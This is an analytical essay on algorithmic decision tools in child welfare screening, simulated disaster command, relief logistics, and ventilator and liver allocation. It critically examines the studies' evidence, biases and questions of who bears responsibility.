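A flood model learns from whether a street flooded. The Allegheny model learns from whether a judge removed a child, which can happen only after the agency has investigated:

removal rate in the records = share investigated × share removed once investigated

Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, judges would remove 10% of reported children from their homes if the agency investigated every report. The agency investigates 60% of reports in the poorer neighbourhood and 40% in the richer one, so its records show removal rates of 6% and 4%. A model trained on these records would rate children in the poorer neighbourhood as one and a half times as likely to be removed, even though the danger is the same. If the agency follows the scores, it will investigate even more reports in the poorer neighbourhood, and the next model will be trained on the results.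 Researchers call this a biased outcome label, because the model predicts recorded removals, which are a distorted measure of the danger to children.

The inputs can be biased as well. Using public mental health services leaves a record that paying a private therapist doesn't. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that such scores reflect the excessive surveillance of some families. According to Defector's sharply critical article *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing*, New York City's main model uses 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and earlier investigations that found nothing.

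A risk score might only predict the agency's own habits, and the best way to check is to test it against something the agency doesn't decide. In Colorado, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment, and the pattern held within each racial and income group. The score therefore predicts more than the agency's habits. But this test doesn't show that a score of 15 means the same danger for a poor child as for a rich one, and poverty itself can lead to hospital visits.

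Defenders also point out that workers used the same records inconsistently before the tool existed. By the county's account, screeners used to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk cases and turn away a quarter of the highest-risk ones. But "risk" here means the tool's score, so some of those decisions may have been sensible responses to what the caller said. Grimon and Mills offer better evidence of missed cases. In California, most children first confirmed as victims between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

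It is also unclear whether the Allegheny workers or the score predicted removals better. Stapleton and colleagues first found the score alone more accurate, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, the workers were 50.4% accurate and the score 48.4%, and the researchers concluded that neither could be called more accurate. They doubt that removal is the right test, since workers aren't trying to predict it.

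### Families who cannot see their score

Families and their lawyers in Allegheny County aren't allowed to know the scores, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. A parent whose score was wrong because of the database fault had no way to find out or object. The county replies that investigators never see the score either, so it can't influence their conclusions. New York's agency similarly says its algorithms only determine which cases staff review first. Both replies are about what happens after a family has been selected, but the investigation itself is intrusive. A county could at least let parents check the records behind a score for mistakes, without publishing the model.

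Disability raises the same problem. A 2023 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union found that the Allegheny tool gave higher scores to households with disabled residents, according to the incident-database entry *Pennsylvania County's Family Screening Tool Allegedly Exhibited Discriminatory Effects*. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, July 2026) reported that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by the tool had been open since 2022 without public findings. The report's publisher, Project Milk Carton, campaigns for more openness about such tools.

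### Where the tools stand

Agencies elsewhere have had mixed results. Project Milk Carton (2026), in a later part of the same series, reports that Illinois ended its program in 2017 after it had rated more than 4,100 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, yet failed to flag children who did die. An early Los Angeles pilot correctly identified 171 cases but raised 3,829 false alarms, so about 4% of its alerts were correct. Los Angeles later tried a different model and, in late 2024, decided to adopt it permanently. Oregon dropped its tool after the Associated Press investigated Allegheny's.

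In 2026 the federal government offered state and tribal agencies $6 million for pilots of predictive analytics, with call screening among the permitted uses. At least one pilot has another purpose. Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) reports that Indiana will spend its $600,000 over three years on matching children already in state care with foster families.

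## Commanding a simulated disaster response

In the Colorado trial of child-abuse scores, the algorithm could not decide alone because the law requires an investigation of some reports whatever the risk. Nobody gets hurt if an algorithm fails in a simulated disaster, so researchers can put people, algorithms or both in charge of the same emergency and compare the results.

*Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) simulated chemical spills at several sites in a crowded city. The team in charge had 60 minutes to contain the spills and keep casualties low. Meanwhile, the chemicals spread, residents moved about, and emergency calls and social media posts brought conflicting reports.

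Six experts in fields such as emergency response, chemical engineering and logistics worked in teams of three, each with an incident commander (the person in overall charge), a chemical specialist and a logistics officer. Five AI agents, built on a language model that also reads images, merged the reports, forecast the spread, planned the use of resources, looked for flaws in plans and presented results to the experts.

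The researchers compared four arrangements:

- **People alone** used spreadsheets, printed-style maps and a chat room.
- **AI alone** ran the whole response after the commander had set the goal.
- **Approval** meant that the agents wrote one complete plan and the commander accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, they started again.
- **Shared work** meant that software assigned each task to a person or an agent. Everyone used the same live map, agents had to give reasons and evidence, and experts could take over any task.

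| Average of 20 runs | People alone | AI alone | Approval | Shared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 185.4 | 240.1 | 112.9 | 31.5 |
| Minutes to contain a spill | 55.2 | 24.1 | 41.8 | 29.5 |
| Resources sent wrongly | 8.1% | 42.5% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Experts' workload (0 to 100) | 68.3 | – | 81.2 | 24.7 |

Working alone, the AI agents were the fastest, but they sent resources to the wrong place so often that more people were harmed than under any other arrangement. The experts alone made few such mistakes but were too slow. When the two shared the work, there were 83% fewer casualties than with the experts alone, which would be a very large synergy.

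### The commander as a bottleneck

The experts had their highest workload when they had to approve the agents' plans. They described "total responsibility, but no control", because checking a finished plan meant working through the whole problem again. Twenty-eight minutes into one run, an unexpected explosion released more chemicals. The agents took four minutes to write a new 25-step plan. The commander, busy with other things, rejected it, and the response stalled for eight minutes. Melih and colleagues mark their chart of this episode as a "placeholder", so the timings may be illustrative.

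Approving each step separately would avoid the 25-step surprise but create a queue. If requests arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, a standard formula gives the average delay, including the check itself:

average delay in hours = 1 / (requests the commander can check per hour − requests that arrive per hour)

A commander who needs two minutes per request can check 30 an hour. If 20 arrive an hour, the average delay is six minutes. At 27 requests an hour it is 20 minutes, and at 29 it is an hour. If the algorithm completed half of the 27 requests without approval, the average delay for the rest would fall to less than four minutes. The commander could also shorten the queue by checking less carefully, but then more bad requests would get through.

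Such queues also form without AI. *Artificial Intelligence or Human Decision-making*, by Milić, Bilić and Janeš, reports that over-centralised approvals delayed work in the field after the 2011 earthquake in Van, Turkey.

In the chemical spill, requiring human approval still cut casualties by more than half compared with AI alone, although containing a spill took about 18 minutes longer. The bottleneck is a reason to choose carefully which steps need approval, but not to stop requiring it altogether.

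### Assigning tasks automatically

In the shared-work arrangement, software gave every task a list of required skills, each from 0 to 1, and every person and agent a list of abilities on the same scale. It then measured how well the two lists matched:

match = (abilities · requirements) / (length of abilities × length of requirements)

The dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared items. The software searched for good matches that kept everyone within their maximum workload, and the experts could overrule its proposals.

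This formula compares the balance of skills, not their level. Suppose a task requires 0.8 in chemistry and 0.6 in ethical judgement. A beginner with 0.08 and 0.06 gets a perfect match of 1, while an expert with 1.0 in both gets 0.99. If both are available, the software would assign the task to the beginner. An emergency service would need a different formula, or a minimum ability for each task.

When Melih and colleagues removed automatic assignment and had the commander assign every task by hand, casualties rose from 31.5 to 91.3 and workload from 24.7 to 69.8. They say the commander spent the whole time "playing secretary". Replacing the shared map with a chat log raised casualties more, to 142.8, and removing the agents' explanations and the experts' structured feedback raised them to 119.5. Automatic assignment made the smallest difference to casualties of the three, and a team without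 it still did better than one under the approval arrangement.

### Six experts and a custom simulator

The size of the benefit is hard to believe. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, when people were better than the algorithm, as they were here, teams beat people alone by an average g of 0.46. The figures for shared work and people alone imply a g of about 9 if the published margins are standard deviations, and about 2 if they are standard errors. Melih and colleagues call the reduction significant but report no significance test.

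The 20 runs also drew on the same six experts, not 20 independent teams. If the experts shared the work equally, each played about 30 hour-long sessions across the three arrangements that involved people, plus sessions in versions with parts removed. They would have improved with practice, and the paper doesn't give the order in which they tried the arrangements.

The researchers built both the simulator and the system that won in it. They decided how fast the chemicals spread, how the residents reacted and what counted as a wrongly sent resource. One of the AI agents used its own models to forecast chemical clouds and crowd panic. If those models resembled the simulator's, the agent's forecasts would be much more accurate in the simulated city than in a real one.

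The approval arrangement was also a weak baseline, because real commanders can usually amend a plan, ask a question or approve part of it. Shared work gave the experts all these options as well as the map and the explanations, so the comparison can't establish Melih and colleagues' claim that people need to be "peers" of the AI. A commander who could edit the plan might have achieved much of the same gain.

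### The Velika Gorica earthquake exercise

In 2022, the Croatian city of Velika Gorica held a civil protection exercise based on a destructive early-morning earthquake. Milić and colleagues use it to discuss AI and human judgement, and their abstract reports "findings" in favour of a hybrid of the two. But their comparison involved no AI system, and they state that they analysed no data from the exercise and did not compare people working with and without AI.

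They compare AI and people in a table based on earlier publications, rating AI as faster and more consistent, and people as better at improvising and at ethical judgement. The sources for AI's advantages in speed and coordination date from 2004, long before today's systems. Their proposed division of work may be sensible, but the exercise provides no evidence for it.

### Labelling tweets and photographs

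*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an algorithm. The 61 participants were 19 disaster victims, 30 volunteers and 12 "stakeholders" involved in rescue or relief. Each scenario had five steps. Participants judged whether a tweet with a picture was informative, what kind of humanitarian matter it concerned and how severe the damage was, then classified damage in a satellite image and a drone image. At each step they could ask for another example.

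The algorithm used image and text models to estimate how likely each label was, then a second program to choose a label from those estimates. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 82% for simply choosing the most likely label and 61% to 66% for the three groups of people. The people did not see the models' estimates, so the study did not test a human-algorithm team.

This was a test of labelling. The program drew the items for each step at random, so the five steps didn't form one developing disaster, and participants didn't have to send out crews. The test also favoured the algorithm, because its developers had trained it on the same collections of labelled images. They had merged some damage classes, so that minor damage counted as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" in drone images. A person who judged the damage correctly could therefore easily choose the wrong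 button.

Some of the published results also contradict each other. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 5 and ended the scenario, and the best possible total was 5. Dcruz and colleagues report that the algorithm got a perfect total in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios and averaged 1.4. But even if the other 73 scenarios had all scored −5, the lowest score in the stated range, the average would be 4.6. An algorithm that was right 88% of the time at each step would average about 1.1 and get a perfect total in about 53% of scenarios, so the reported count of perfect totals is probably wrong.

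### Planning deliveries over damaged roads

Logistics is closer to what a commander does, and parts of it suit automation well. *AI Models for Crisis Management* (December 2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes Lokab, a project for planning civil-defence logistics when infrastructure is severely damaged. Lokab uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions, usually in a simulation, and learns which sequences earn the highest reward. People set the program's objective by defining that reward.

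Milani, Arnold and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding Reinforcement Learning Modeling Capabilities in Emergency Supply Distribution via Action Masking*, give a worked version of such an objective. One depot supplies several places, and the program tries to minimise the cost of trips plus the cost of shortages. For a place that runs short, the second cost is:

shortage cost = e^a × (e^d − 1) × e^(d × units short)

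Here e is about 2.718, and the researchers set a to 3 and d to 1.5. A place that is one unit short then adds about 313 to the total, and a place that is two units short adds about 1,405. The program would therefore split a two-unit shortage evenly between two villages, which adds about 627, rather than leave one village two units short and the other fully supplied.

If d were 0.5, the same choices would cost about 43 and 35, so the program would concentrate the shortage on one village, other things being equal. The program's choice switches when d is about 0.69. Whoever sets d is therefore making a value judgement about fairness, perhaps without knowing it, and a commander who sees only the finished delivery plan may not know that anyone made it.

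The program must also choose only deliveries that are physically possible. Milani and colleagues use action masking, which blocks any delivery that exceeds the depot's stock before the program chooses. A planner could block deliveries over a collapsed bridge in the same way. With three places and little stock, reinforcement learning beat a simple rule that looked two steps ahead. But with five places, its costs were 33% higher than that rule's, while a rule that looked only one step ahead came within 8% of the two-step rule and took under five minutes to compute.

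Route planning also requires knowing which roads are open. *Dynamic Routing for Disaster Response*, from the German geoinformation institute HeiGIT, describes a system that uses satellite-based information about flooded and damaged roads to plan routes for aid groups. In Madagascar, HeiGIT's *AILAS* project uses photographs from dashboard cameras on Red Cross vehicles to train a model to classify roads as passable or impassable.

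Suppose a truck can reach a clinic in 30 minutes over a bridge or in 70 minutes by a detour. If the bridge is closed, the truck has to turn back and arrives after 100 minutes. With an 80% chance that the bridge is open, the direct route takes 44 minutes on average, and a program that minimises average time would choose it. But if a patient at the clinic needs the delivery within 80 minutes, only the detour is sure to get it there in time. The program can choose the detour if someone enters the deadline.

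Matching people to jobs works similarly. Deutsche Telekom's *Intelligente Algorithmen sollen im Katastrophenschutz helfen* (2023) describes an app designed to assign volunteers to tasks by skill and availability, taking account of working hours, rest periods, travel time and how busy each site is. An algorithm can check these limits for a thousand volunteers faster than a coordinator working by telephone.

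### What stays with the commander

In the chemical-spill simulation, the agents calculated routes and allocations, but the commander made the final decisions on strategy. Milić and colleagues also leave ethical dilemmas and trade-offs between agencies to people. A commander might have to choose between reinforcing a flood wall and evacuating a hospital, and better routing doesn't determine which matters more.

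Agencies may also have conflicting claims to the same resource. The news agency dpa's *Experten drängen auf bessere Abstimmung in der Krise* reports on interviews with 55 German specialists, who described a food retailer whose stocks appeared in both military and civilian emergency plans. They considered coordination the main weakness, and blamed a lack of binding procedures more than a lack of technology. A shared database could expose the double booking, and Fraunhofer's *An AI-Driven Platform to Better Protect the Public* (2026) describes a planned dashboard that combines data from different sources to help responders work together. But somebody with authority over both sides would still have to decide who gets the food.

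Departures from the plan are harder to assign to either people or algorithms. After the simulated explosion, the logistics officer took two hazardous-materials teams off a lower-priority task without waiting for a recommendation. People need the power to do this when they notice that the plan no longer fits. But an algorithm that recalculates every minute may detect the problem first, so it makes sense to let it propose changes and leave the decision to people.

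### What a convincing exercise would need

Emergency services already hold large exercises that could test these systems. *Digitale Unterstützung für Einsatzleitung* (2026), a press release from the Austrian university IT:U, says that a tool combining social media posts with satellite images performed well at a NATO exercise in Bulgaria in September 2025. The release gives no results for teams working without the tool. No published study appears to have compared these ways of commanding a real disaster.

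A fair test would need many more teams. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 63 teams in each of two groups, or 378 people in total in teams of three, to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (a g of 0.5). About 32 teams could be enough if every team tried both arrangements, in random order and on different scenarios, and if each team's two scores were moderately correlated.

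People who did not build the system should write the scenarios and fix the scoring in advance. The scenarios should include false reports, failed networks and events missing from the algorithm's training, with human role-players for at least some of the callers and officials. The comparison should include a commander who can edit the AI's plan. Milić and colleagues suggest measuring delays in coordination, the flow of supplies and the consistency of public messages. Evaluators should also record the worst errors, since a good average could hide an evacuation route that led into the chemical cloud.

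The next step could be to run the software silently during real floods and compare its plans with what the commander did. This would expose impossible routes and double-booked crews without putting anyone at risk, but it could not show how many people the software's plan would have saved.

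## Deciding who gets scarce intensive care

The delivery program that Milani and colleagues tested could split a shortage evenly between two villages. A ventilator, which breathes for a patient whose lungs are failing, normally supports only one person at a time. If two patients need the last ventilator, the one who goes without it will probably die.

Suppose an algorithm predicts the following for two patients, and that its predictions are perfectly calibrated:

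| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the ventilator | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of survival with it | 60% | 50% |
| Further years of life after survival | 5 | 40 |
| Expected lives saved by the ventilator | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expected life-years saved | 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.20 × 40 = 8 |

A hospital that wants to save the most lives should treat A, and one that wants to save the most years of life should treat B. A better prediction of A's survival couldn't reverse the second ranking, because even if the ventilator were certain to save A, it would add only 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 years.

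A hospital might compromise by counting only the first few years after treatment. If it counts five, A gains 1.5 years and B gains 1, so A gets the ventilator. If it counts ten, A still gains 1.5 but B gains 2, so B gets it. The gains are equal at 7.5 years. No medical fact determines whether the hospital should count five years or ten. Other people would reject the calculation and toss a coin, because A and B each have one life to lose.

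### The rules written in 2020

Crisis standards of care are rules for rationing treatment when an emergency overwhelms hospitals. Many American authorities wrote or revised theirs in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found public guidance on allocating ventilators in only 26 states, and this guidance varied significantly.

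Most of these rules use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score that doctors developed in the 1990s to describe how ill a patient is. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems:

SOFA = lungs + circulation + kidneys + liver + blood clotting + consciousness

A total of 0 means all six organ systems are working normally, and 24 is the worst possible score. The rules then divide the totals into priority groups. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) compared three influential sets of rules in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*. A patient with a score of 8 would be in the second group under Pennsylvania's and New York's rules, but in the first under Maryland's.

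The rules also differ in what they add to the score. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, turned several of them into computer code. The Pennsylvania framework favours workers in essential jobs with a high risk of infection, because they are useful to others in a pandemic. The Canadian one doesn't, partly because a critically ill health worker may not recover in time to help anyone. Some criteria couldn't be coded. For example, only a doctor can apply New York's exclusion of "any other conditions" that would cause death almost immediately.

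Massachusetts scored patients by adding their SOFA group (1 to 4 points) to a rating of long-term survival. The rating was 4 points if death was likely within a year, 2 for a serious condition that shortens life, and 0 otherwise. Patients with lower totals had priority. From late April 2020, the 2 points applied when a doctor expected death within five years. A patient expected to live six more years therefore ranked equally with one expected to live forty if their SOFA groups matched.

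The choice of scoring guideline affects who is refused treatment. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same critically ill patients. One put 4.3% of admissions in the lowest-priority group and the other put 8.9% there, and the two groups differed substantially in which patients they included.

### How well the score predicts death

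Researchers often judge how well a score like SOFA predicts death by the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a worse score than a randomly chosen survivor. This figure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* reports 0.735 for SOFA and 0.628 for age alone among intensive care patients without COVID-19. Among COVID-19 patients, age was the better predictor, at 0.795 compared with 0.679 for SOFA. *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model* also reports that age predicted better than SOFA in a cohort of 15,112 patients at 86 American centres.

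The score was less accurate for COVID-19 than for older diseases. One likely reason is that COVID-19 mainly attacked the lungs. A patient whose lungs had failed completely but whose other organs still worked would score only 4 out of 24. The rules relied on this score, but hospitals could not have checked its accuracy for the new disease in advance.

Ventilator rationing was rare in the United States, so most evidence on the rules comes from simulations. In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) applied New York's guideline to the records of a hospital system that had 263 ventilators before the pandemic, starting on the day when demand passed 250. Under the guideline, patients who aren't improving enough after a trial period lose their ventilators to new patients. Over 15 days, about 164 of 674 patients would have lost a ventilator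 or never received one.

All these patients had actually received ventilators, so the researchers knew who had survived. Of the patients the rule would have denied a ventilator or taken off one, 44.4% had survived. Of the new patients who would have received the freed ventilators, 34.8% had survived. The rule would have led to the deaths of about 73 survivors in order to treat about 53 others who survived. The difference in survival rates falls just short of statistical significance (P = .06), but there is no sign that the rule worked as intended.

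The guideline penalized slow recovery too heavily. Nearly half of the patients it selected had been on a ventilator for at least a week and had a middling score or a low one that wasn't falling, and 60.6% of this group had survived. Missing data caused the opposite error, making some very sick patients appear well, because the program followed the common practice of counting missing tests as normal. Among new patients in the top priority group, 30.7% lacked data for at least three of the six parts of the score, and only a fifth of these patients survived.

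When Walsh and colleagues subdivided the lowest priority group by current SOFA score, survival among the patients selected for rationing fell to 25.3%. The revised rule selected more people, about 188, but only about 47 of them would have lived. The researchers tested the rule on the same patient records that had led them to revise it, so it may do less well elsewhere.

### Lives, years and equal treatment

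The conflict between A and B may be less common than the example suggests. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) applied six rules to 3,707 admissions in Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. The simulation paired patients at random, gave a ventilator to one of each pair and assumed that the other died. The table shows the gain over a lottery per 1,000 patients. The last three columns count lives per 1,000 patients in each group.

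| Rule | Lives | Life-years | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 3,419 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado (SOFA, other illness and age) | 26.3 | 2,681 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Exact SOFA score | 16.6 | 842 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York (three SOFA groups) | 13.1 | 409 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland (SOFA groups and other illness) | 8.5 | 423 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

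Treating the youngest first saved the most lives and the most years of life. In Rochester, 90% of ventilated patients aged 25 to 34 survived, compared with 69% of those aged 65 to 74, so a patient like B, with decades ahead, would usually also have had the better chance of survival. A hospital setting a policy might not have to choose between saving lives and saving years, though a doctor could still face that choice with an individual pair like A and B. An age rule could also be challenged legally as discrimination.

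New York's rule did poorly partly because it rarely distinguished between patients. About 86% of admissions fell into its top group, so about three-quarters of randomly chosen pairs of patients would have tied and gone to a lottery. Narrower groups save more lives, but they also mean that a one-point difference in score can determine which of two patients with almost the same prospects gets intensive care.

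Herington and colleagues did find a conflict between saving lives and equality. New York's rule helped the three racial groups about equally, whereas the age rule mainly helped Black and Hispanic patients, who were younger on average. The researchers call choosing New York's rule for the sake of equality "levelling down", meaning that it holds some groups back with little benefit to the others. The term fits when New York's rule is compared with the exact SOFA score. Using the exact score would have saved many more Black and Hispanic patients, while about one more white patient per 1,000 would have died. The term fits less well when the comparison is with the age rule, under which about nine more white patients per 1,000 would have died than under New York's rule.

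### Two sources of racial disparity

A score can disadvantage a group by overestimating its members' risk. Miller and colleagues examined 111,885 intensive care admissions from 2014 and 2015. In the top priority group of the Pennsylvania system, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients. To equalise the death rates of patients eligible for treatment, the researchers had to raise the SOFA limits for Black patients by two points. By that standard, up to 15.6% of Black patients would have wrongly lost their place in the top group during a severe shortage.

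The kidney part of the score was one cause because it depends on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, which tends to be higher in Black patients than in white patients with equally healthy kidneys. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 patients in which SOFA and two other scores overestimated deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

Those patients were from before the pandemic. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black COVID-19 patients in Connecticut were more likely than white patients to have a score of at least 6. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black COVID-19 patients, but no significant difference in deaths. In Rochester, however, white patients had the higher scores, so a hospital can't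 assume the national pattern holds among its own patients.

An accurate score can also direct treatment away from a group whose members arrive sicker. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) examined 498 intensive care patients whom six Boston-area hospitals scored in spring 2020 to prepare for rationing, which never became necessary. The Massachusetts score predicted deaths about equally well for Black and white patients, but it put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of all other patients.

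Better statistics can correct the first problem but not the second. If poverty and discrimination have made people sicker, an accurate prediction will reflect that. Whether a hospital should compensate for this, and how many lives it may give up to do so, is a value judgement. Miller and colleagues mention reserving some places for people from disadvantaged areas. In the Boston simulation, more people would have died under a lottery than under the score, although a lottery sounds fairer. In a mild shortage, 23 people who had survived would have died under the lottery, compared with 8 under the score, and the lottery didn't consistently help any racial group.

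### No ground truth for the weights

Many people conclude from cases like A and B that a machine should not make such choices. One argument is that an algorithm learns by comparing its answers with the correct ones, and nothing that happens later will show whether five years of A's life should have counted for more than forty of B's. Developers could train it on surveys or on doctors' past decisions, but it would then predict what people prefer or what doctors do, and either could be unjust.

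This is a good argument against letting an algorithm find the weights, but a much weaker one against letting it apply weights that people have chosen in advance, as the town council could do by voting for an evacuation threshold in spring. Doctors have no ground truth for values either, so the argument can't show that a doctor at the bedside will choose better.

### Reasons for the patient who is refused

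A second argument is that a family whose father is refused a ventilator deserves a reason they can understand and dispute. A complex learned model may not provide one. But a points rule can be clearer than a doctor, because "his score was 13 and the limit was 11" is easier to check than "in our clinical judgement he was unlikely to benefit". If the family asks why the limit is 11, a person still has to explain it.

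A published rule can be challenged, as happened in Massachusetts. The state issued its guidelines on 7 April 2020. Critics objected that counting existing illnesses would disadvantage disabled people and racial minorities, and on 20 April the state published a revision that used doctors' estimates of life expectancy instead. The critics could not have objected so quickly if the policy had been unwritten and known only to several hundred doctors.

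Replacing a list of illnesses with doctors' estimates of life expectancy may not have helped the people the change was meant to protect. In the Boston hospitals, nurses who rated illnesses from the records before the change put 19 of 230 patients (8%) in the worst category for long-term survival. Afterwards, doctors put 43 of 268 (16%) there. Among Black patients, the share rose from 3 of 35 (9%) to 9 of 44 (20%). These were different patients at different times, and the numbers are too small to establish that doctors were harsher.

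### Who can bear the responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and foresee what it will do. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so it seems unfair to blame either of them if it does harm. Robert Sparrow similarly argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could properly bear responsibility. He thought it wrong to use such weapons because a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths.

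A similar gap in responsibility could arise in intensive care if a hospital let a learning system choose between patients. Such a gap is harder to find in the rules of 2020, because SOFA is a sum of six numbers and always gives the same result for the same inputs. A committee chose it, a government or hospital adopted it, and both can be held responsible for knowing how accurate it was. A hospital can also accept responsibility for a learned system before using it, though a promise to pay compensation may not satisfy a family who want somebody to answer for a death.

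John Danaher, another philosopher, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that such gaps in responsibility can be welcome. Some choices, he points out, involve doing wrong whichever option is taken, and making them harms the people who must choose. Handing part of the choice to a machine may spare them, for example when a doctor has to remove a ventilator from one patient to treat another. But a hospital might then be under less pressure to avoid the shortage, because nobody would have to feel responsible for its results.

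Keeping a person in charge of an automated system can shield the system and its makers from blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this problem the "moral crumple zone", because the nearest person may absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. If a doctor has thirty seconds to approve a computer's ranking of patients and no practical way to check it, her signature adds little to the decision but gives the family somebody to blame.

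Elish argues against oversight in name only, and a hospital can respond in two ways. It can give the doctor time, information and the power to overrule the ranking, or it can state openly that the rule determines the decision and that the institution is responsible for it. *Hiding Behind Machines* raises the further possibility that people use artificial agents to help them evade punishment.

### Aversion to machines in moral decisions

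*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of how people judge machines that make decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants consistently preferred that machines not make these decisions, even when the outcome was good, partly because they thought machines can neither fully think nor feel. The researchers tried three ways to reduce this aversion, including limiting the machine to advice. Some showed promise, but the aversion was difficult to eliminate.

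Later experiments suggest that it depends on the choice. *Hiding Behind Machines* reviews several in which people were reluctant to let an algorithm decide when the result affected somebody else. Most of these involved money, which is very different from allocating ventilators. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* used two well-known imaginary cases. In the trolley dilemma, someone can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the tram's path.

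Participants disliked an AI making the decision in the trolley case. In the footbridge case they cared less about who decided and more about what the decision was, and they objected to pushing the man whether a human or an AI did it. Rationing may contain both kinds of case. Choosing which of two new patients gets a free ventilator resembles diverting the trolley, while taking one from a patient already using it may feel more like pushing the man. In the New York simulation, withdrawing ventilators from patients already using them accounted for 94% of the rationing. If the comparison holds, putting a human in charge would do little to make the guideline acceptable, because people would object to the act itself.

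The intensive care nurses interviewed for *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) were more concerned with accountability. In seven focus groups in Istanbul, 38 nurses discussed imagined situations, including one with a persuasive but misleading AI recommendation. They would accept AI advice only if they could question, check, delay or overrule it, and they thought that whoever is accountable must have the authority to decide. One nurse said "We cannot blame AI" and expected to be at fault if a patient came to harm.

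This is Elish's worry from the nurse's point of view. But none of the situations concerned rationing, and more than nine in ten of the nurses rarely or never used AI for problems on the ward. The Ohio State experiment also casts doubt on their confidence that they would check everything, because nursing students in it followed wrong predictions with the patient's data in front of them.

### The case for a fixed rule

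Hospitals already have rules for rationing intensive care. New York's 2015 guideline, for example, sorts patients by a score and breaks ties by lottery. A clerk could apply it by hand, and a computer would reach the same result sooner. Moral objections to automating such a rule must therefore apply to the rule itself or to something the computer adds, such as a formula that nobody can inspect.

Consistency also has moral value. Two patients with the same prospects should have the same chance of treatment, whichever doctor is on duty and however well their relatives argue. Without a rule, hospitals usually treat whoever arrives first. Walsh and colleagues (2026) note that this favours people with transport, good information and trust in hospitals. Doctors' judgements can also reflect prejudice, as Riviello and colleagues point out, and no one can test them unless they are written down.

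Applying a rule consistently also means repeating its mistakes. SOFA's kidney component would have counted against Black patients in every hospital that used it, whereas individual doctors' prejudices vary. But researchers could measure the error because the score was fixed, and changing the score was much easier than correcting several thousand doctors would have been. Colorado changed its version of the score in 2021 to reduce the error.

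The strongest reason to keep some discretion is that a rule leaves out relevant facts. A missing blood test may make a dying patient look well, or a high score may come from a drug that will wear off in an hour. Staff need to be able to correct these errors. If they must record their reason each time, the hospital can later check whether they made exceptions equally for all kinds of patient.

### Ranking patients for a liver

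Britain has gone further and let a score rank patients for a scarce treatment every day. Until 2018, transplant centres largely chose which of their own patients received a donated liver. Since then, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge, has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients on a national list. A computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible patient from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. In simplified form:

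benefit = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years without a transplant

This formula settles a question that the ventilator rules left open. It gives priority according to how much difference the liver would make to a patient, rather than by need alone or the chance of a good result alone. Once the institution had made that value judgement, a program could apply it to every liver. The patient's surgeon can still decline the offer, but can't choose another patient to receive the liver.

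The dispute that followed was largely about the words "over five years". Suppose a woman of 30 would live for 3 of the next 5 years without a transplant and 4.75 with one, a benefit of 1.75 years. A man of 65 would live for 1 year without it and 4 with it, a benefit of 3 years, so he ranks first. If the transplant would eventually give her 30 extra years and him 8, a lifetime measure would rank her first. The ranking depends on how many years are counted, as it did for patients A and B.

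In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on younger patients who faced long waits and doctors who believed the score put these patients at a disadvantage. Attia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. They had also described implausible results for some patients with liver cancer in a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*.

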